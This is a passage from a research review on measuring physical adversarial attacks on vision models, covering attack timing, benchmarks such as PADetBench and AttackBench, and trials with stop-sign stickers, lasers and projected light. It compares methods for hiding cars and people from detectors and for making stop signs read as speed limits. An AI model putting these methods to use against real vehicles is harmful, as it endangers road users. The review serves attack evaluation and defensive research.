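*Spoofing the Latent State* (2026) tests both cases in one experiment, on a robot planner that compares camera images with a picture of the goal. The attacker either alters the goal picture once, before the task begins, or alters the live camera image every time the planner makes a new plan. The optimisation takes roughly half a second per image in both versions, but it delays the attack only in the live one.

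One stored result may not suit every view of a sign. Ten distances, five angles and four lighting conditions give 200 combinations, which AdvLB would need about 46 minutes to search on surrogates at 13.76 seconds each. That could well be less than the time needed to record the training scenes and train a policy. A table of the resulting beams would respond about as quickly as the policy, but it would be less accurate between the stored views and would grow quickly with each added condition.

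A fair timing study should include such a table of stored results. If a learned attack is faster than a live search but no better than the table, its advantage comes from preparing in advance, not from the training. Live search is the right comparison when the attacker can't predict what matters about the scene, such as which object will appear or what people will be wearing.

### DynamicPAE: training time against search time

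*DynamicPAE* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports the kind of training times that are missing for the lasers. Its generator takes in a scene and produces a patch meant to stop an object detector from finding a person in it. The paper compares the generator with projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard many-step gradient attack, which optimises a new patch for every image. Both attacks had full access to the victim detector, the generator during training and PGD during each search, so the results concern speed and strength, not transfer to an unknown model.

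On an Nvidia A40, a data-centre card, PGD took between 175 and 703 seconds per batch of 32 images, depending on the detector. The generator took 87 milliseconds per batch on the same card, so it was at least 2,000 times as fast. On a laptop with a modest graphics card, the generator took 11 milliseconds per image. These times cover only computing, and a physical attacker would also need a camera to take the picture and a screen to show the patch.

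These tests measure attack strength by AP50, the detector's average precision, which combines how many people it finds with how many of its detections are correct. A lower AP50 means a stronger attack. Without an attack, the detector YOLOv5-s scored 79.0% on COCO, a large public collection of photographs. The next table shows how its score fell as the generator and T-SEA, a static patch, were trained for longer.

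| T-SEA: training time | T-SEA: AP50 | DynamicPAE: training time | DynamicPAE: AP50 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.7 h | 58.9% | 0.7 h | 28.8% |
| 1.3 h | 57.0% | 1.4 h | 21.5% |
| 2.7 h | 53.0% | 2.8 h | 19.1% |
| 5.4 h | 48.9% | 5.7 h | 17.8% |
| 10.8 h | 48.3% | 11.3 h | 17.3% |
| 21.6 h | 47.9% | 22.6 h | 14.7% |

The generator took no longer to train than the static patch, because most of the computation in both cases is running the detector forwards and backwards. After 0.7 hours, the generator was already much stronger than the static patch was after a full day. Most of the generator's improvement came in the first 2.8 hours, and it gained only about four points after that.

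### The break-even point

To compare the generator with PGD at equal strength, one can take the version that trained for 0.7 hours and reached an AP50 of 28.8%. PGD reached 27.5% on the same detector and collection of photographs in about 295 seconds per batch. Since 0.7 hours is 2,520 seconds,

2,520 ÷ 295 ≈ 8.5

and the training pays off during the ninth batch, after about 270 images. A slightly weaker PGD run, which reached 29.0%, took 230 seconds. Against that run, the training pays off after about 11 batches, or 350 images.

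Full training took 22.6 hours, the time PGD needs for about 276 batches, or 8,800 images. But the fully trained generator is much stronger than any of these PGD runs. Between 128 and 2,048 steps, each fourfold increase in PGD's steps lowered the AP50 by 11 or 12 points. If that trend continued, PGD would match the fully trained generator at about 20 minutes per batch, and the break-even point would be about 2,200 images.

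These numbers combine results from separate tests, so the details need checking. The batch size for the 295-second run isn't reported, but it was almost certainly 32, because PGD took 288 seconds on the same detector in the timing test, which used batches of 32. If the 295 seconds were for a single image, the generator would save time overall after only nine images.

Hu, Liu and colleagues also used different hardware, timing training on an Nvidia A800 and PGD on an A40, which is generally slower for this work. If the A800 is twice as fast, training on the A40 would take 1.4 hours, and the break-even point would rise to about 550 images.

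The two attacks may not be exactly equal in strength either. PGD's patches were scored at newly drawn positions, whereas the AP50 values for different training times seem to come from a test where the generator knew the exact position. For the fully trained generator, new positions raised the AP50 from 14.9% to 16.3%. A similar change would make the 0.7-hour version slightly weaker than the PGD run. A few hundred images are probably enough to make up for the time spent on a short training run, while full training needs thousands. Neither figure includes the work of collecting the training photographs, which were freely available here but might not be for a particular road.

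PGD took 295 seconds for 32 images, or about nine seconds per image. That is a fair average for the time per use, but not for judging whether an attack can meet a deadline, because a single image processed alone may take longer. A graphics card processes the images in a batch in parallel and may be partly idle when it has only one. In *Spoofing the Latent State*, a search took about 0.5 seconds for one frame alone but 0.06 seconds per frame in a batch. An attacker who faces one car at a time has to plan around the time for one frame alone.

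### When the search is stronger

In the main test, the patch's position, size and rotation varied at random, as they would if the attacker couldn't place it exactly. This variation changes PGD's gradients from step to step, so PGD makes slow progress. Hu, Liu and colleagues also ran a test without these spatial transformations, on a different collection of photographs.

| Attack on YOLOv5-s | Varied placement: time | Varied placement: AP50 | Fixed placement: time | Fixed placement: AP50 |
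|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PGD, 8 steps | – | – | 1.2 s | 48.0% |
| PGD, 32 steps | – | – | 4.6 s | 11.5% |
| PGD, 128 steps | 18.6 s | 50.4% | 18.0 s | 3.4% |
| PGD, 512 steps | 74.1 s | 38.0% | 71.5 s | 1.7% |
| PGD, 2,048 steps | 296.5 s | 27.0% | – | – |
| DynamicPAE | 0.1 s | 16.3% | 0.09 s | 13.7% |

With fixed placement, PGD overtook the generator after 32 steps, which took less than five seconds, and with more steps it prevented almost all detections. With varied placement, it was still well behind the generator after five minutes. After 128 steps it was also behind the static T-SEA patch, which reached 48.2% without any search.

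The change of photographs may explain part of the difference, but a search plausibly does better with fixed placement because it can tailor the patch to one exact image. Hu, Liu and colleagues accept that PGD may be stronger if it has enough steps and works on the same image under the same conditions, but consider the time it needs unacceptable. The results with varied placement are more relevant to a car that moves while the search runs, while those with fixed placement may be more relevant to a fixed camera and a patient attacker.

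### An offline start for an online search

An attack can combine preparation and search. *ROOM* (Guesmi, Khasawneh and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack by two time budgets: T_off, the time available before the attacker sees the image, and T_on, the time available afterwards. An ordinary search has no T_off and unlimited T_on, while a universal pattern (a static attack on digital images) has the reverse.

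ROOM uses both budgets. Before the image arrives, it runs an ordinary targeted attack on sample images from one class, using the same target class for all of them. It then keeps the perturbation that correlates most strongly with the others. When a new image of that class arrives, PGD starts from the stored perturbation instead of zero or random noise and improves it until T_on runs out.

Guesmi and colleagues tested this on digital images with full access to the victim classifier. On ImageNet, ROOM reached 60% success at 16 images a second. Ordinary PGD reached the same success rate only at 0.625 images a second, so ROOM was about 26 times as fast.

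The results by number of steps suggest a smaller benefit. The table shows the ImageNet classifier's accuracy under attack, so lower values mean a stronger attack.

| PGD steps | Random start | ROOM start |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 71.9% | 55.6% |
| 3 | 28.1% | 20.9% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 8.4% |
| 20 | 0% | 0% |

The attack was weaker after three steps from the stored disturbance than after five steps from random noise, so the better start saved fewer than two steps. This is hard to reconcile with a 26-fold gain in speed, so the timed tests probably used different settings. There is good evidence for the smaller claim that starting from a stored disturbance helps when the deadline allows only a few steps, but makes no difference once there is time for 20.

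The same idea would suit the laser attacks. A search could start from the static beam, or from the beam that ELA suggests, and use the remaining time to adapt it to the scene. Such a hybrid requires offline preparation time and has a noticeable deployment latency, and a tester should report both.

### Seconds or model calls?

Many papers give every attack the same number of iterations instead of measuring running time. Suya and colleagues tested whether that is fair. They ran 11 transfer attacks for 100 iterations each, trying to make the DenseNet201 classifier return a chosen label. SMI-FGSM, which combines gradient information from several regions of the image, did slightly better than MIDI-FGSM, a simpler attack. When they instead gave every attack 30 minutes per batch of five images, MIDI-FGSM did better because it could complete nearly twice as many iterations in that time.

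MIDI-FGSM's lead over Admix-FGSM, which was small at equal iterations, also grew when both attacks had equal time. MIDI-FGSM reached a success rate of nearly 80% in less time than Admix-FGSM needed for 40 iterations. Suya and colleagues conclude that testers should compare attacks at equal running time, or equal use of another real resource, because an attacker has no reason to care about the number of iterations. However, their 30-minute limit suits an attacker with plenty of time to prepare images, and the attacks might rank differently with a three-second limit.

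Counting model calls is more precise than counting iterations. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) point out in *AttackBench* that some attacks restart several times or tune their own settings, so one iteration may involve many calls. They therefore limited every attack to 2,000 forward and backward passes through the model. A forward pass computes the model's output, and a backward pass computes the gradient.

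Attacks that make nearly the same number of passes through a model can take very different times. On small photographs, one attack made 999 forward and 989 backward passes in 692 seconds, while another made 1,000 and 990 in 282 seconds. On ImageNet, two attacks that each made 1,000 forward passes took 1,294 and 334 seconds. The software, the handling of batches and calculations outside the model can all contribute to such differences. Cinà and colleagues measured these times on a shared computing cluster, where other jobs may also have affected them. Suya and colleagues avoided this problem by running only one experiment at a time on their machine.

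Queries to the victim need a separate count, because they can cost money or expose the attacker. Suya and colleagues compared two attacks that receive only the victim's label. BayesOpt, which builds a statistical model to choose each query, succeeded more often with the same small number of queries. RayS, which chooses queries with less computation, succeeded far more often in the same running time. An attacker might therefore prefer BayesOpt when paying for each query and RayS when able to query freely. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) also found that, of two attacks that both used 360 queries, one was at least 4.5 times as fast as the other. A one-shot attacker calls only surrogates, and those calls matter only for the time and computing they take.

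The main weakness of measuring attack time in seconds is that the result depends on the machine. Ratios between attacks may be more stable. In the same experiments with 360 queries, one attack was 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast as another on three combinations of graphics card and model. But a ratio measured on a data-centre card may not hold on a small roadside computer, especially if only one of the attacks benefits from large batches.

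Reporting both counts and seconds avoids most of these problems. *Don't Waste the Noise* (2026) reports both for an attack that needs one extra gradient calculation before it starts. The attack's running time was very close to that of the attack it builds on, and a control with matched computation showed that the extra gradient did not explain its higher success. The attack also needed many more forward passes than another group of attacks, so the paper doesn't claim that it needs little computation in general. Testers should also report the graphics card, the batch size and the steps they timed, since differences in these could change the DynamicPAE break-even point by a factor of two or more.

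### Curves of success against time

Any single time limit can favour one attack, but a curve shows the results at every limit. *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* (2025) plots the victim model's accuracy against the share of the full computation that each attack uses. MI-FGSM, which carries momentum from one step to the next, was the strongest of the established attacks but lost much of its strength with fewer iterations, a drop that a table with one budget would not have shown.

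For physical attacks, the horizontal axis should be the time since the attacker first observed the scene, and the vertical axis should be P(D). A logarithmic time scale can show both milliseconds and minutes. The curve for a static attack is a horizontal line from the start. The curve for a learned attack stays at zero until its deployment latency has passed, then rises quickly to its success rate. The curve for a search usually rises more slowly, and may fall again if the car moves away from the view the search used.

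Each point on a search's curve needs its own run, with the time limit fixed in advance. Intermediate results from one long run can mislead, because many attacks adjust their steps to the planned length. Suya and colleagues, for example, normally set the step size to the maximum permitted change divided by the number of iterations. A 100-iteration run has therefore made smaller changes by its tenth iteration than a 10-iteration run has. The tester should also score each result on the frames the victim sees after the attack is in place, not on the frame the search worked on.

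A second plot should show offline preparation time in hours on the horizontal axis and success at a fixed deadline on the vertical axis. DynamicPAE's training times already provide most of the data for this plot, and they show that an attacker with three hours would lose little success by stopping training early.

For the lasers, a tester could run AdvLB on surrogates with time limits of 0.2, 1, 3, 10 and 30 seconds, and also let it start its search from the static beam. If AdvLB came close to ELA's success rate within 0.2 seconds, training ELA's policy would offer no advantage, even in speed. If AdvLB needed ten seconds, the policy would be useful against passing cars, but not against a car waiting at a junction for half a minute.

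## Benchmarks and surveys that compare many attacks at once

The laser experiments compared a handful of attacks, but researchers have published dozens. A benchmark tests many of them on the same victim models and images. Organisers who run every attack from the start can also limit how much computation each one uses. If they only collect finished patterns, they can test them all in the same way but can't equalise the knowledge, data or time that went into making them. Surveys cover still more attacks by collecting published results, so the numbers they compare come from different tests.

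### PADetBench: the same simulated views for every attack

*PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024) compares 23 physical attacks on 48 object detectors in CARLA, the simulator that Sun and colleagues used for their lasers. Most of the attacks try to hide a vehicle or a person, and a few alter traffic signs. For each attack on vehicles or people, the researchers rendered 7,200 images by combining three objects, ten kinds of weather, two camera elevations, eight directions, five distances and three locations. Every attack appears in the same views, so differences in shadows or camera position can't favour one of them.

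They imported the patterns into the simulator, which renders them as part of the scene. This avoids the shifting and missing light that Phute and colleagues found in tests that paste the pattern on afterwards. They also rendered unaltered objects and, as a control, objects covered in random noise. They ran 8,256 tests in total, divided among an overall evaluation, six evaluations of individual conditions and a smaller evaluation on traffic signs.

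The success rate has an unusual definition here:

ASR = 1 − M_attack ÷ M_clean

M is usually recall, the share of objects present that the detector finds. If a detector finds 80% of cars without an attack and 40% with one, the success rate is 50%. Lian and colleagues prefer recall because it directly measures how many objects the detector misses, but they also report average precision. Because the formula compares two totals, the rate is negative when a detector finds more objects with the pattern than without it. This happened with several attacks on person detection, where most rates were below 20%.

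The vehicle attacks were stronger, but their ranking depended on the detector. The next table gives success rates calculated from the published recall figures. ACTIVE (2023) and CAMOU (2018) are camouflage patterns meant to hide a vehicle from detectors. POOPatch and 3D²Fool instead target models that estimate distances from an image.

| Detector | Random noise | ACTIVE | CAMOU | POOPatch | 3D²Fool |
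|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Faster R-CNN | 43% | 68% | 60% | 51% | 11% |
| DETR | 56% | 69% | 69% | 39% | 51% |
| FreeAnchor | 14% | 12% | 30% | 20% | 9% |
| RepPoints | 8% | 39% | 10% | 15% | 3% |
| YOLOv5 | 0% | 1% | −1% | 0% | 0% |

ACTIVE is far ahead on RepPoints, CAMOU leads on FreeAnchor, and nothing works on YOLOv5. On Faster R-CNN, random noise hid more vehicles than five of the eight vehicle attacks did, so much of the apparent success there comes from covering a car with any busy pattern. The benchmark includes random noise as a control but doesn't subtract its effect from the success rates.

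The results also depend on the measure. On FreeAnchor, ACTIVE does slightly worse than noise by recall but better by average precision, at 53% against 37%. Lian and colleagues write that ACTIVE exceeds 70% on some detectors. In the overall results, this is true by average precision, which gives 92% on DETR, but its highest rate by recall is 69%.

### How far the PADetBench rankings apply

Lian and colleagues studied the conditions separately by varying the weather, location, distance and camera angle in smaller sets of 100 images. They found that each attack's performance changed easily with such conditions. An overall ranking therefore depends on the mix of views. PADetBench gives its five distances equal weight, but they would not occur equally often in a real drive. With only 100 images, a difference of a few points between two attacks may be due to chance.

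The mixture helps explain why the rates are lower than those in the original papers. When Lian and colleagues left out rain, snow, fog, night and long distances, the attacks they repeated on YOLOv7 became notably more effective. They also point out that many of their 48 detectors are newer and more robust than the detectors attacked in the original papers.

Viewing direction is a particular problem for attacks on person detection, because many of them use a flat patch designed to face the camera. Lian and colleagues extended these patches over the person's whole surface to make the comparison fairer. This makes the patches visible from every side, but they then differ somewhat from the attacks their designers tested. The most effective attack on person detection was AdvTexture, whose designers had accounted for three-dimensional viewing. The results are more useful for judging which patterns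 work when the camera could be anywhere than for judging which work when a person walks straight towards it.

PADetBench scores finished patterns and sets no limit on the queries, training time or model access used to make them, so its rankings mix attacks made with different knowledge and resources. ACTIVE's lead over CAMOU on RepPoints could come from a better method, more computation or a surrogate that resembles RepPoints more closely. The same table even includes attacks on distance estimation, and one of these, POOPatch, beats several attacks designed for detectors.

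All the patterns are also static. A search, a learned policy or the DynamicPAE generator would have to run inside the simulator and respond to each view, so none of them could enter the benchmark as a finished file. Hu, Liu and colleagues tested transfer separately from their main comparison to distinguish an attack's strength from the attacker's knowledge of the target model. The generator kept its lead in the transfer test when they prepared the attacks on RT-DETR-L, a robust surrogate.

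The 48 detectors are also not independent of one another. Their configuration files show that all were trained on the same collection of photographs, COCO, and that at least 31 use ResNet-50 to extract features from the image. An average over all the detectors therefore mostly describes those built on ResNet-50. EfficientNet, RTMDet and the YOLO detectors, which were among the most resistant, use other networks. But the choice of network can't fully explain the differences in resistance, because DDQ uses ResNet-50 and resisted almost every vehicle attack.

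### Traffic sign classifiers that are easy to fool

Much of the research on traffic signs has used two networks, LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN, named after the photo datasets they are normally trained on, LISA from the United States and GTSRB from Germany. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*, Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024) asked whether attacks on these networks also work on others. They trained both networks, a third sign-specific network called CNN-STN, and five general-purpose image classifiers on both datasets. They had full access to every model and prepared one inconspicuous and one visible pattern for each.

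In a digital test, the goal was to make the models trained on LISA classify a stop sign as a speed limit of 45. With the inconspicuous pattern, the three sign networks returned this label with scores between 80% and 95%. ResNet18, DenseNet and EfficientNet also returned it, but with scores between 31% and 47%. Neither pattern worked on MobileNetV2 or ShuffleNetV2. Accuracy on unaltered images did not predict this difference, since LISA-CNN and MobileNetV2 both classified 99.71% of the LISA test images correctly.

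Pavlitska and colleagues then printed the altered stop signs for the three sign networks, pinned them to a white wall and moved a camera towards them. The table gives the targeted success rates.

| Network | Trained on LISA: inconspicuous | Trained on LISA: visible | Trained on GTSRB: inconspicuous | Trained on GTSRB: visible |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% | 1.71% | 39.14% |
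| GTSRB-CNN | 52.01% | 61.0% | 2.71% | 4.62% |
| CNN-STN | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Changing the training data for LISA-CNN reduced the success rate of the inconspicuous attack from 100% to less than 2%. Pavlitska and colleagues suspect that models trained on LISA are weaker because the dataset is smaller. Their version of LISA has 6,834 images in 16 classes, while GTSRB has 51,839 images in 43 classes. The number of classes and the target label changed along with the amount of data, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. The patterns for CNN-STN worked digitally but, with one exception, failed completely in print, and the researchers could only partly explain this.

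Eykholt and colleagues' earlier high success rates for stickers on a stop sign came from LISA-CNN trained on LISA, the combination that was easiest to fool in these results. Their experiment is still good evidence that stickers on a real sign can mislead a classifier, but its success rates are a poor estimate for classifiers in general. Pavlitska and colleagues note that even recent attacks usually rely on the same two networks. This objection doesn't apply to Sun and colleagues' laser tests, which used general-purpose classifiers.

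However, it would be wrong to apply a fixed discount to every older success rate. Pavlitska and colleagues didn't test the general-purpose classifiers with printed signs, and their digital comparison used only one picture of each of two kinds of sign. They also used the same attack settings for every model, so MobileNetV2 may have resisted because the settings suited it badly, and another attack might have succeeded.

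### AttackBench: equal computation and the best known solution

*AttackBench* mainly addresses whether a failed attack reflects a strong model or a badly run attack. Cinà and colleagues tested 20 digital attacks that use gradients, in 102 software implementations, on image classifiers. A counter around each model limits each attack to 2,000 passes per image. The program keeps the best altered image each attack finds, because many attacks return only their last attempt, which may be worse.

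The score doesn't depend on success at one permitted size of change, since an attack can do well at one size and badly at another. Instead, Cinà and colleagues plot the model's accuracy against the permitted size, ε. The area under this curve, A, is smaller for a stronger attack. For comparison, they construct an imaginary best attack by taking, for each image, the smallest successful change that any of the implementations found. Its area is A*. If ρ is the model's accuracy without an attack and ε₀ is the size at which the best attack has defeated the model on every image, then

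local optimality = (ρε₀ − A) ÷ (ρε₀ − A*)

Suppose a model is 90% accurate and ε₀ is 10. An attack that never succeeded would leave an area of 9. If the best attack leaves an area of 3 and the tested attack leaves 4.5, they reduce the area by 6 and 4.5 respectively, so the tested attack scores 4.5 ÷ 6, or 75%. An attack's average score over several models is its global optimality, which determines its ranking.

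None of the attacks reached 100%, so each was beaten on some images by another attack that found a smaller change. Some of the largest differences were between implementations of the same attack, so an attack's name alone is not enough to identify what someone tested. The original version of APGD, a gradient attack that adjusts its own step size, scored 90.9% in one test on small photographs, but the version in the ART software library scored 26%. The ART version started from five random points instead of one and used up its passes before trying smaller changes. In another test, on ImageNet, the original version scored 39.1% and a different library's version scored 97%, apparently because the two measured the model's error differently.

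*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), the follow-up, summarises the earlier experiments without adding a new set of attacks, and discusses the consequences for people who certify models. It traces unreliable tests to mismatched models and measures, unchecked implementations and unequal computation. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust, but a model can pass a test that uses a weak attack and still be easy to fool.

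### What a benchmark of physical attacks could borrow

The counter would be useful for any attack that prepares on surrogate models. It also works for gradient-free searches such as AdvLB and AdvLS, which use only forward passes, though Cinà and colleagues left such attacks to future work. The limit of 2,000 passes per image suits a searched attack but not a static or learned one, which may use millions of passes in training and then one or none per scene. A physical benchmark should therefore count passes before the encounter separately from those during it. It would also need to count camera frames and equipment movements, which take time without using the model.

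AttackBench keeps the best result found so far, which it identifies from the victim's outputs. A one-shot test would have to use the surrogates' outputs instead.

For physical attacks, success can also be plotted against the size of the change, such as the area of a printed patch or the power of a laser beam. But patches and lasers have no common scale, so a single ranking of both would depend on an arbitrary rule for converting one measure into the other.

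A simulator would make it easiest to compare an attack with the best known solution. PADetBench already tests every attack in the same views, so a tester could separate the views in which every attack fails to hide the object from those in which only some fail. For an attacker with one attempt, however, the best result from 20 attacks would be an upper bound rather than a fair target, and it would rise whenever someone added a stronger attack.

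### The hiPAA score: one number from many papers

The decade survey by Wei, Tang and colleagues, in its final version of 2024, covers 86 physical attacks on 15 kinds of task. Its authors considered it too difficult to replicate so many physical experiments, so they scored the attacks from the original papers. Their score, hiPAA, is a weighted sum of six parts, each between 0 and 1:

hiPAA = 0.3 × effectiveness + 0.2 × robustness + 0.2 × stealthiness + 0.1 × aesthetics + 0.1 × practicability + 0.1 × economics

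Effectiveness is the relative loss of accuracy, 1 − (accuracy under attack ÷ accuracy without it), with both figures taken from the paper that introduced the attack. Robustness is the share of six factors (other models, lighting, background, distance, angle and rotation) considered in that paper. Thirty people rated stealthiness, aesthetics and practicability on a scale from 1 to 5. Economics reflects the cost of making the physical object or light source, which Wei and colleagues estimated when a paper didn't give it.

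AdvLB's component scores are 0.88, 0.67, 0.85, 0.41, 0.81 and 0.92, which give a weighted total of 0.78. AdvLS gets 0.69, mostly because its effectiveness is only 0.66. These scores don't show which laser attack is stronger, because they are based on separate tests in the two original papers. The survey also lists AdvLS among attacks on sign detectors, although its designers tested it on classifiers. The score doesn't include queries, feedback or the time an attack takes, so a search that needs hundreds of queries is not marked down relative to an attack that acts once.

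Dividing by the original accuracy corrects for victims that make many errors without an attack, but not for victims that are unusually easy to fool, such as LISA-CNN, or for tests at close range. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that effectiveness combines inconsistent measures and set-ups, and advise readers to interpret it cautiously.

PADetBench shows that the survey's pooled figures can be misleading. The survey gives the vehicle camouflage CAMOU an effectiveness of 0.32, against 0.64 for DTA and 0.76 for FCA, two later camouflage attacks. But when Lian and colleagues tested all three in simulation for PADetBench, CAMOU reduced recall more than either of the others on most of the 48 detectors. PADetBench has its own limitations, but its ranking is better evidence of the attacks' relative strength because it compared them on the same detectors and views.

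The robustness part has a different weakness: it counts the factors researchers considered rather than measuring how well the attack worked under them. An attack that loses most of its effectiveness at a distance can get the same credit for that factor as one that loses none.

The weights also affect the ranking. CPAttack, a patch with an effectiveness of 1.00, scores 0.57 overall, while AdvCam, with an effectiveness of only 0.40, scores 0.64 because people found it much less conspicuous. If the weight of effectiveness rose from 0.30 to 0.37 and the other weights shrank in proportion, CPAttack would score higher than AdvCam. Wei and colleagues accept that no fixed set of weights suits every purpose and suggest that users might set their own.

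The human ratings are the most comparable part of the survey because the same 30 people answered the same questions about the attacks. PADetBench and AttackBench have no such ratings. These ratings matter for a physical attack because a passer-by may notice and remove it. A reader can use the survey's ratings for stealthiness and take the success rates from a shared test.

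## Trials with real objects, light and cameras

PADetBench shows each pattern in thousands of simulated views, but none of the patterns was printed or photographed with a real camera. A simulator reproduces only the effects its designers knew about and could model. To find out whether they missed anything important, a tester has to put the attack on a real object and photograph it. A physical trial can also measure how long the equipment takes to set up.

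An attack that uses real objects isn't necessarily one-shot. The attacker may have designed a sticker with full access to the victim model, or using thousands of its outputs, and a photograph of the sticker wouldn't show this. Physical trials differ widely in how much access the attacker had, so their success rates should be compared as carefully as those of digital trials.

### Laboratory photographs and drive-by videos

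Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues (2017) found no standard way to test physical attacks and proposed a two-stage trial in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models*, an earlier version of the stop sign study by Eykholt and colleagues. In the laboratory stage, the researchers photograph the altered sign with a stationary camera from various distances and angles. In the drive-by stage, they film it from a moving car and classify every tenth frame. They had full access to both classifiers and counted an attack as a success only if the classifier gave the label they had chosen beforehand.

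| Classifier | Alteration | Laboratory photographs | Drive-by frames |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| LISA-CNN | Poster with faint changes | 15 of 15 (100%) | 37 of 37 (100%) |
| LISA-CNN | Abstract stickers | 15 of 15 (100%) | 28 of 33 (84.8%) |
| LISA-CNN | Stickers resembling graffiti | 10 of 15 (66.7%) | – |
| GTSRB-CNN, modified data | Abstract stickers | 12 of 15 (80%) | 28 of 32 (87.5%) |

The laboratory stage helps a tester find the distances and angles at which an attack fails. The drive adds motion, uncontrolled light and the mix of distances that a car's camera would record. It isn't always the harder test, since the stickers for the second classifier did slightly better from the car than in the laboratory.

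The samples are small, however, and even 15 successes in 15 photographs are compatible with a true success rate of about 80%. The 33 drive-by frames span about 330 frames of video, or 11 seconds at 30 frames a second, so they probably come from a single drive toward the sign. The 84.8% figure describes that drive well but is weak evidence about other days or signs.

The trial had no control with random stickers, but this matters less than it would in an untargeted test because only one chosen label counted as a success.

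### Did detectors still see the stop sign?

Lu and colleagues had doubted physical attacks after their tests with small paper signs. Later in 2017, they replied that standard object detectors still recognised the altered stop signs. Part of the disagreement was about cropping. The classifier received only the sign, cropped by hand and reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, whereas a detector receives the whole frame and has to find the sign. The detector evaluates many possible boxes around the sign, so a pattern that works in one crop may fail in another.

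Both results can be correct. The stickers changed the classifier's label, and the detectors still recognized the stop sign. But the reply changed two conditions at once, because it tested a different kind of model and nobody had designed the stickers for those models. It is good evidence that the stickers didn't transfer to those detectors, but not that detectors resist patterns designed for them.

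Which test is more realistic depends on the system. According to *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, some systems use one model to locate and label signs, while others use a detector to find each sign and a separate classifier to label it. The stop sign experiment represents the classifier in a two-model system whose detector crops every sign perfectly.

### Survival-OPT: nearly 200,000 answers from the victim

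Feng, Fernandes and colleagues (2020), in *Query-Efficient Physical Hard-Label Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, used the same two stages for an attacker who can query the victim classifier but see only its final label. A single label gives a search little guidance because it usually stays the same after a small change to the pattern. Their attack, Survival-OPT, therefore tests each pattern under many simulated distances, angles and lighting conditions to estimate how often the pattern produces the chosen label. This share, which they call survivability, tends to rise gradually as a pattern improves.

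The search used just under 200,000 queries to a classifier that was 97.7% accurate on German traffic signs. With the finished stickers on a real stop sign, the classifier returned "speed limit 30" for 88% of the laboratory photographs and 98.5% of the drive-by frames. For comparison, Feng and colleagues combined an existing label-only attack with an existing method for physical patterns, which needed more than ten times as many queries and produced less robust results.

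The attack used the victim's feedback only during digital preparation. Once on the sign, the stickers stayed the same throughout the drive, as in any static attack. The 98.5% is therefore the success rate of one fixed pattern designed using the victim's labels. It doesn't show that labels are more useful than the full access Evtimov and colleagues had, because the classifiers and target labels were different.

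An attacker with a copy of the model on a computer can easily make 200,000 queries. At one query per second, the same queries would take more than two days. Morgulis and colleagues also found that the production car they tested returned labels only while it was moving. For such a car, Survival-OPT is better evidence of what an attacker could do with almost unlimited labels than of what an ordinary attacker could do.

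Feng and colleagues also tested the attack on a microwave oven in the laboratory, trying to make a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet classify it as a "CRT screen". The model ranked that label first in 40% of cases and in the top two in 86%. Only the top-two figure is close to the result for the stop sign.

### CAPAA: projected light on classifiers it was not designed for

Projectors let researchers change an attack without touching the object. In *CAPAA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) placed ten objects in front of a projector and photographed each with seven camera settings: the original position, four other angles and two other focal lengths. For each object, they first trained a network to predict how projected patterns would appear to the camera. They then optimised a pattern in this simulation, using three classifiers at once, and repeated this with four limits on how visible the pattern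 could be.

Across all objects, camera settings, limits and the three classifiers, CAPAA caused an error in 689 of 840 cases, or 82.0%. An earlier projector attack, SPAA, reached 64.7%, although it was allowed a separate pattern for each classifier. But both attacks had full access to these classifiers during preparation. The supplement contains a more relevant test for a one-shot attacker, with four classifiers that had no part in the preparation:

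| Unseen classifier | SPAA | CAPAA |
|---|---:|---:|
| ConvNeXt-Base | 36.7% | 38.6% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 47.3% | 50.7% |
| MobileNetV3-Large | 54.6% | 58.2% |
| Swin Transformer-Base | 26.7% | 29.3% |

CAPAA's average falls from 82.0% to 44.2%, and its lead over SPAA shrinks from 17 percentage points to 3. Optimising on three classifiers together helped mainly against those three.

Some of the 44.2% may not be due to the attack. Any wrong label counts as a success, and the published tables don't include the classifiers' error rates under plain grey light or random patterns. A classifier might well mislabel an object seen from an unusual angle without any attack.

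The camera's position also affects the success rate. In a further test with a teddy bear and four classifiers, CAPAA succeeded in 94% of cases from the original position and in 49% across several positions.

### VIPA: twenty new camera positions

Han, Deng and Huang (2026), in *VIPA*, tried to make projected patterns work from more positions. For each of five scenes, they took photographs from 18 positions, built a three-dimensional model and optimised one pattern over all 18 views. They then tested the pattern from 20 new positions chosen at random in front of the scene. At each position they projected every attack's pattern in turn before moving the camera, so they compared all the attacks from the same view, which would be much harder to do with stickers.

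| Attack | Any wrong label | Chosen label |
|---|---:|---:|
| SPAA | 58.3% | 7.2% |
| CAPAA | 56.9% | 18.8% |
| VIPA | 74.9% | 32.0% |

Each figure covers 900 cases, from five scenes, 20 positions, three classifiers and three limits on visibility. For untargeted attacks, VIPA beat CAPAA in every scene, by 4 to 37 points. If each scene counts as one observation, the average lead is 18 points, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 34. VIPA is probably better under these conditions, but five scenes are too few to show by how much.

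SPAA did slightly better than CAPAA on untargeted attacks here, although CAPAA had been well ahead in its own trial. The objects, the positions and two of the three classifiers were different, and any of these changes could have reversed the order.

Han and colleagues tested VIPA at 20 positions that were new to the attack, but on the same three classifiers they had used to optimise it, and they report no rate for unseen classifiers. VIPA's 74.9% is therefore comparable with CAPAA's 82.0%, not its 44.2%. Han and colleagues' success formula also doesn't exclude positions from which a classifier would have made a mistake under plain light.

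In a follow-up experiment, the researchers tested how much it helps to optimise an attack for more views. They had dismantled the original scenes, so they built three new ones and varied only the number of views. Untargeted success rose from 50.7% with one view to 79.3% with nine and 90.9% with 18, which is strong evidence that extra views help. Success also depended heavily on the choice of scenes, as the same attack with 18 views had reached only 74.9% in the original five.

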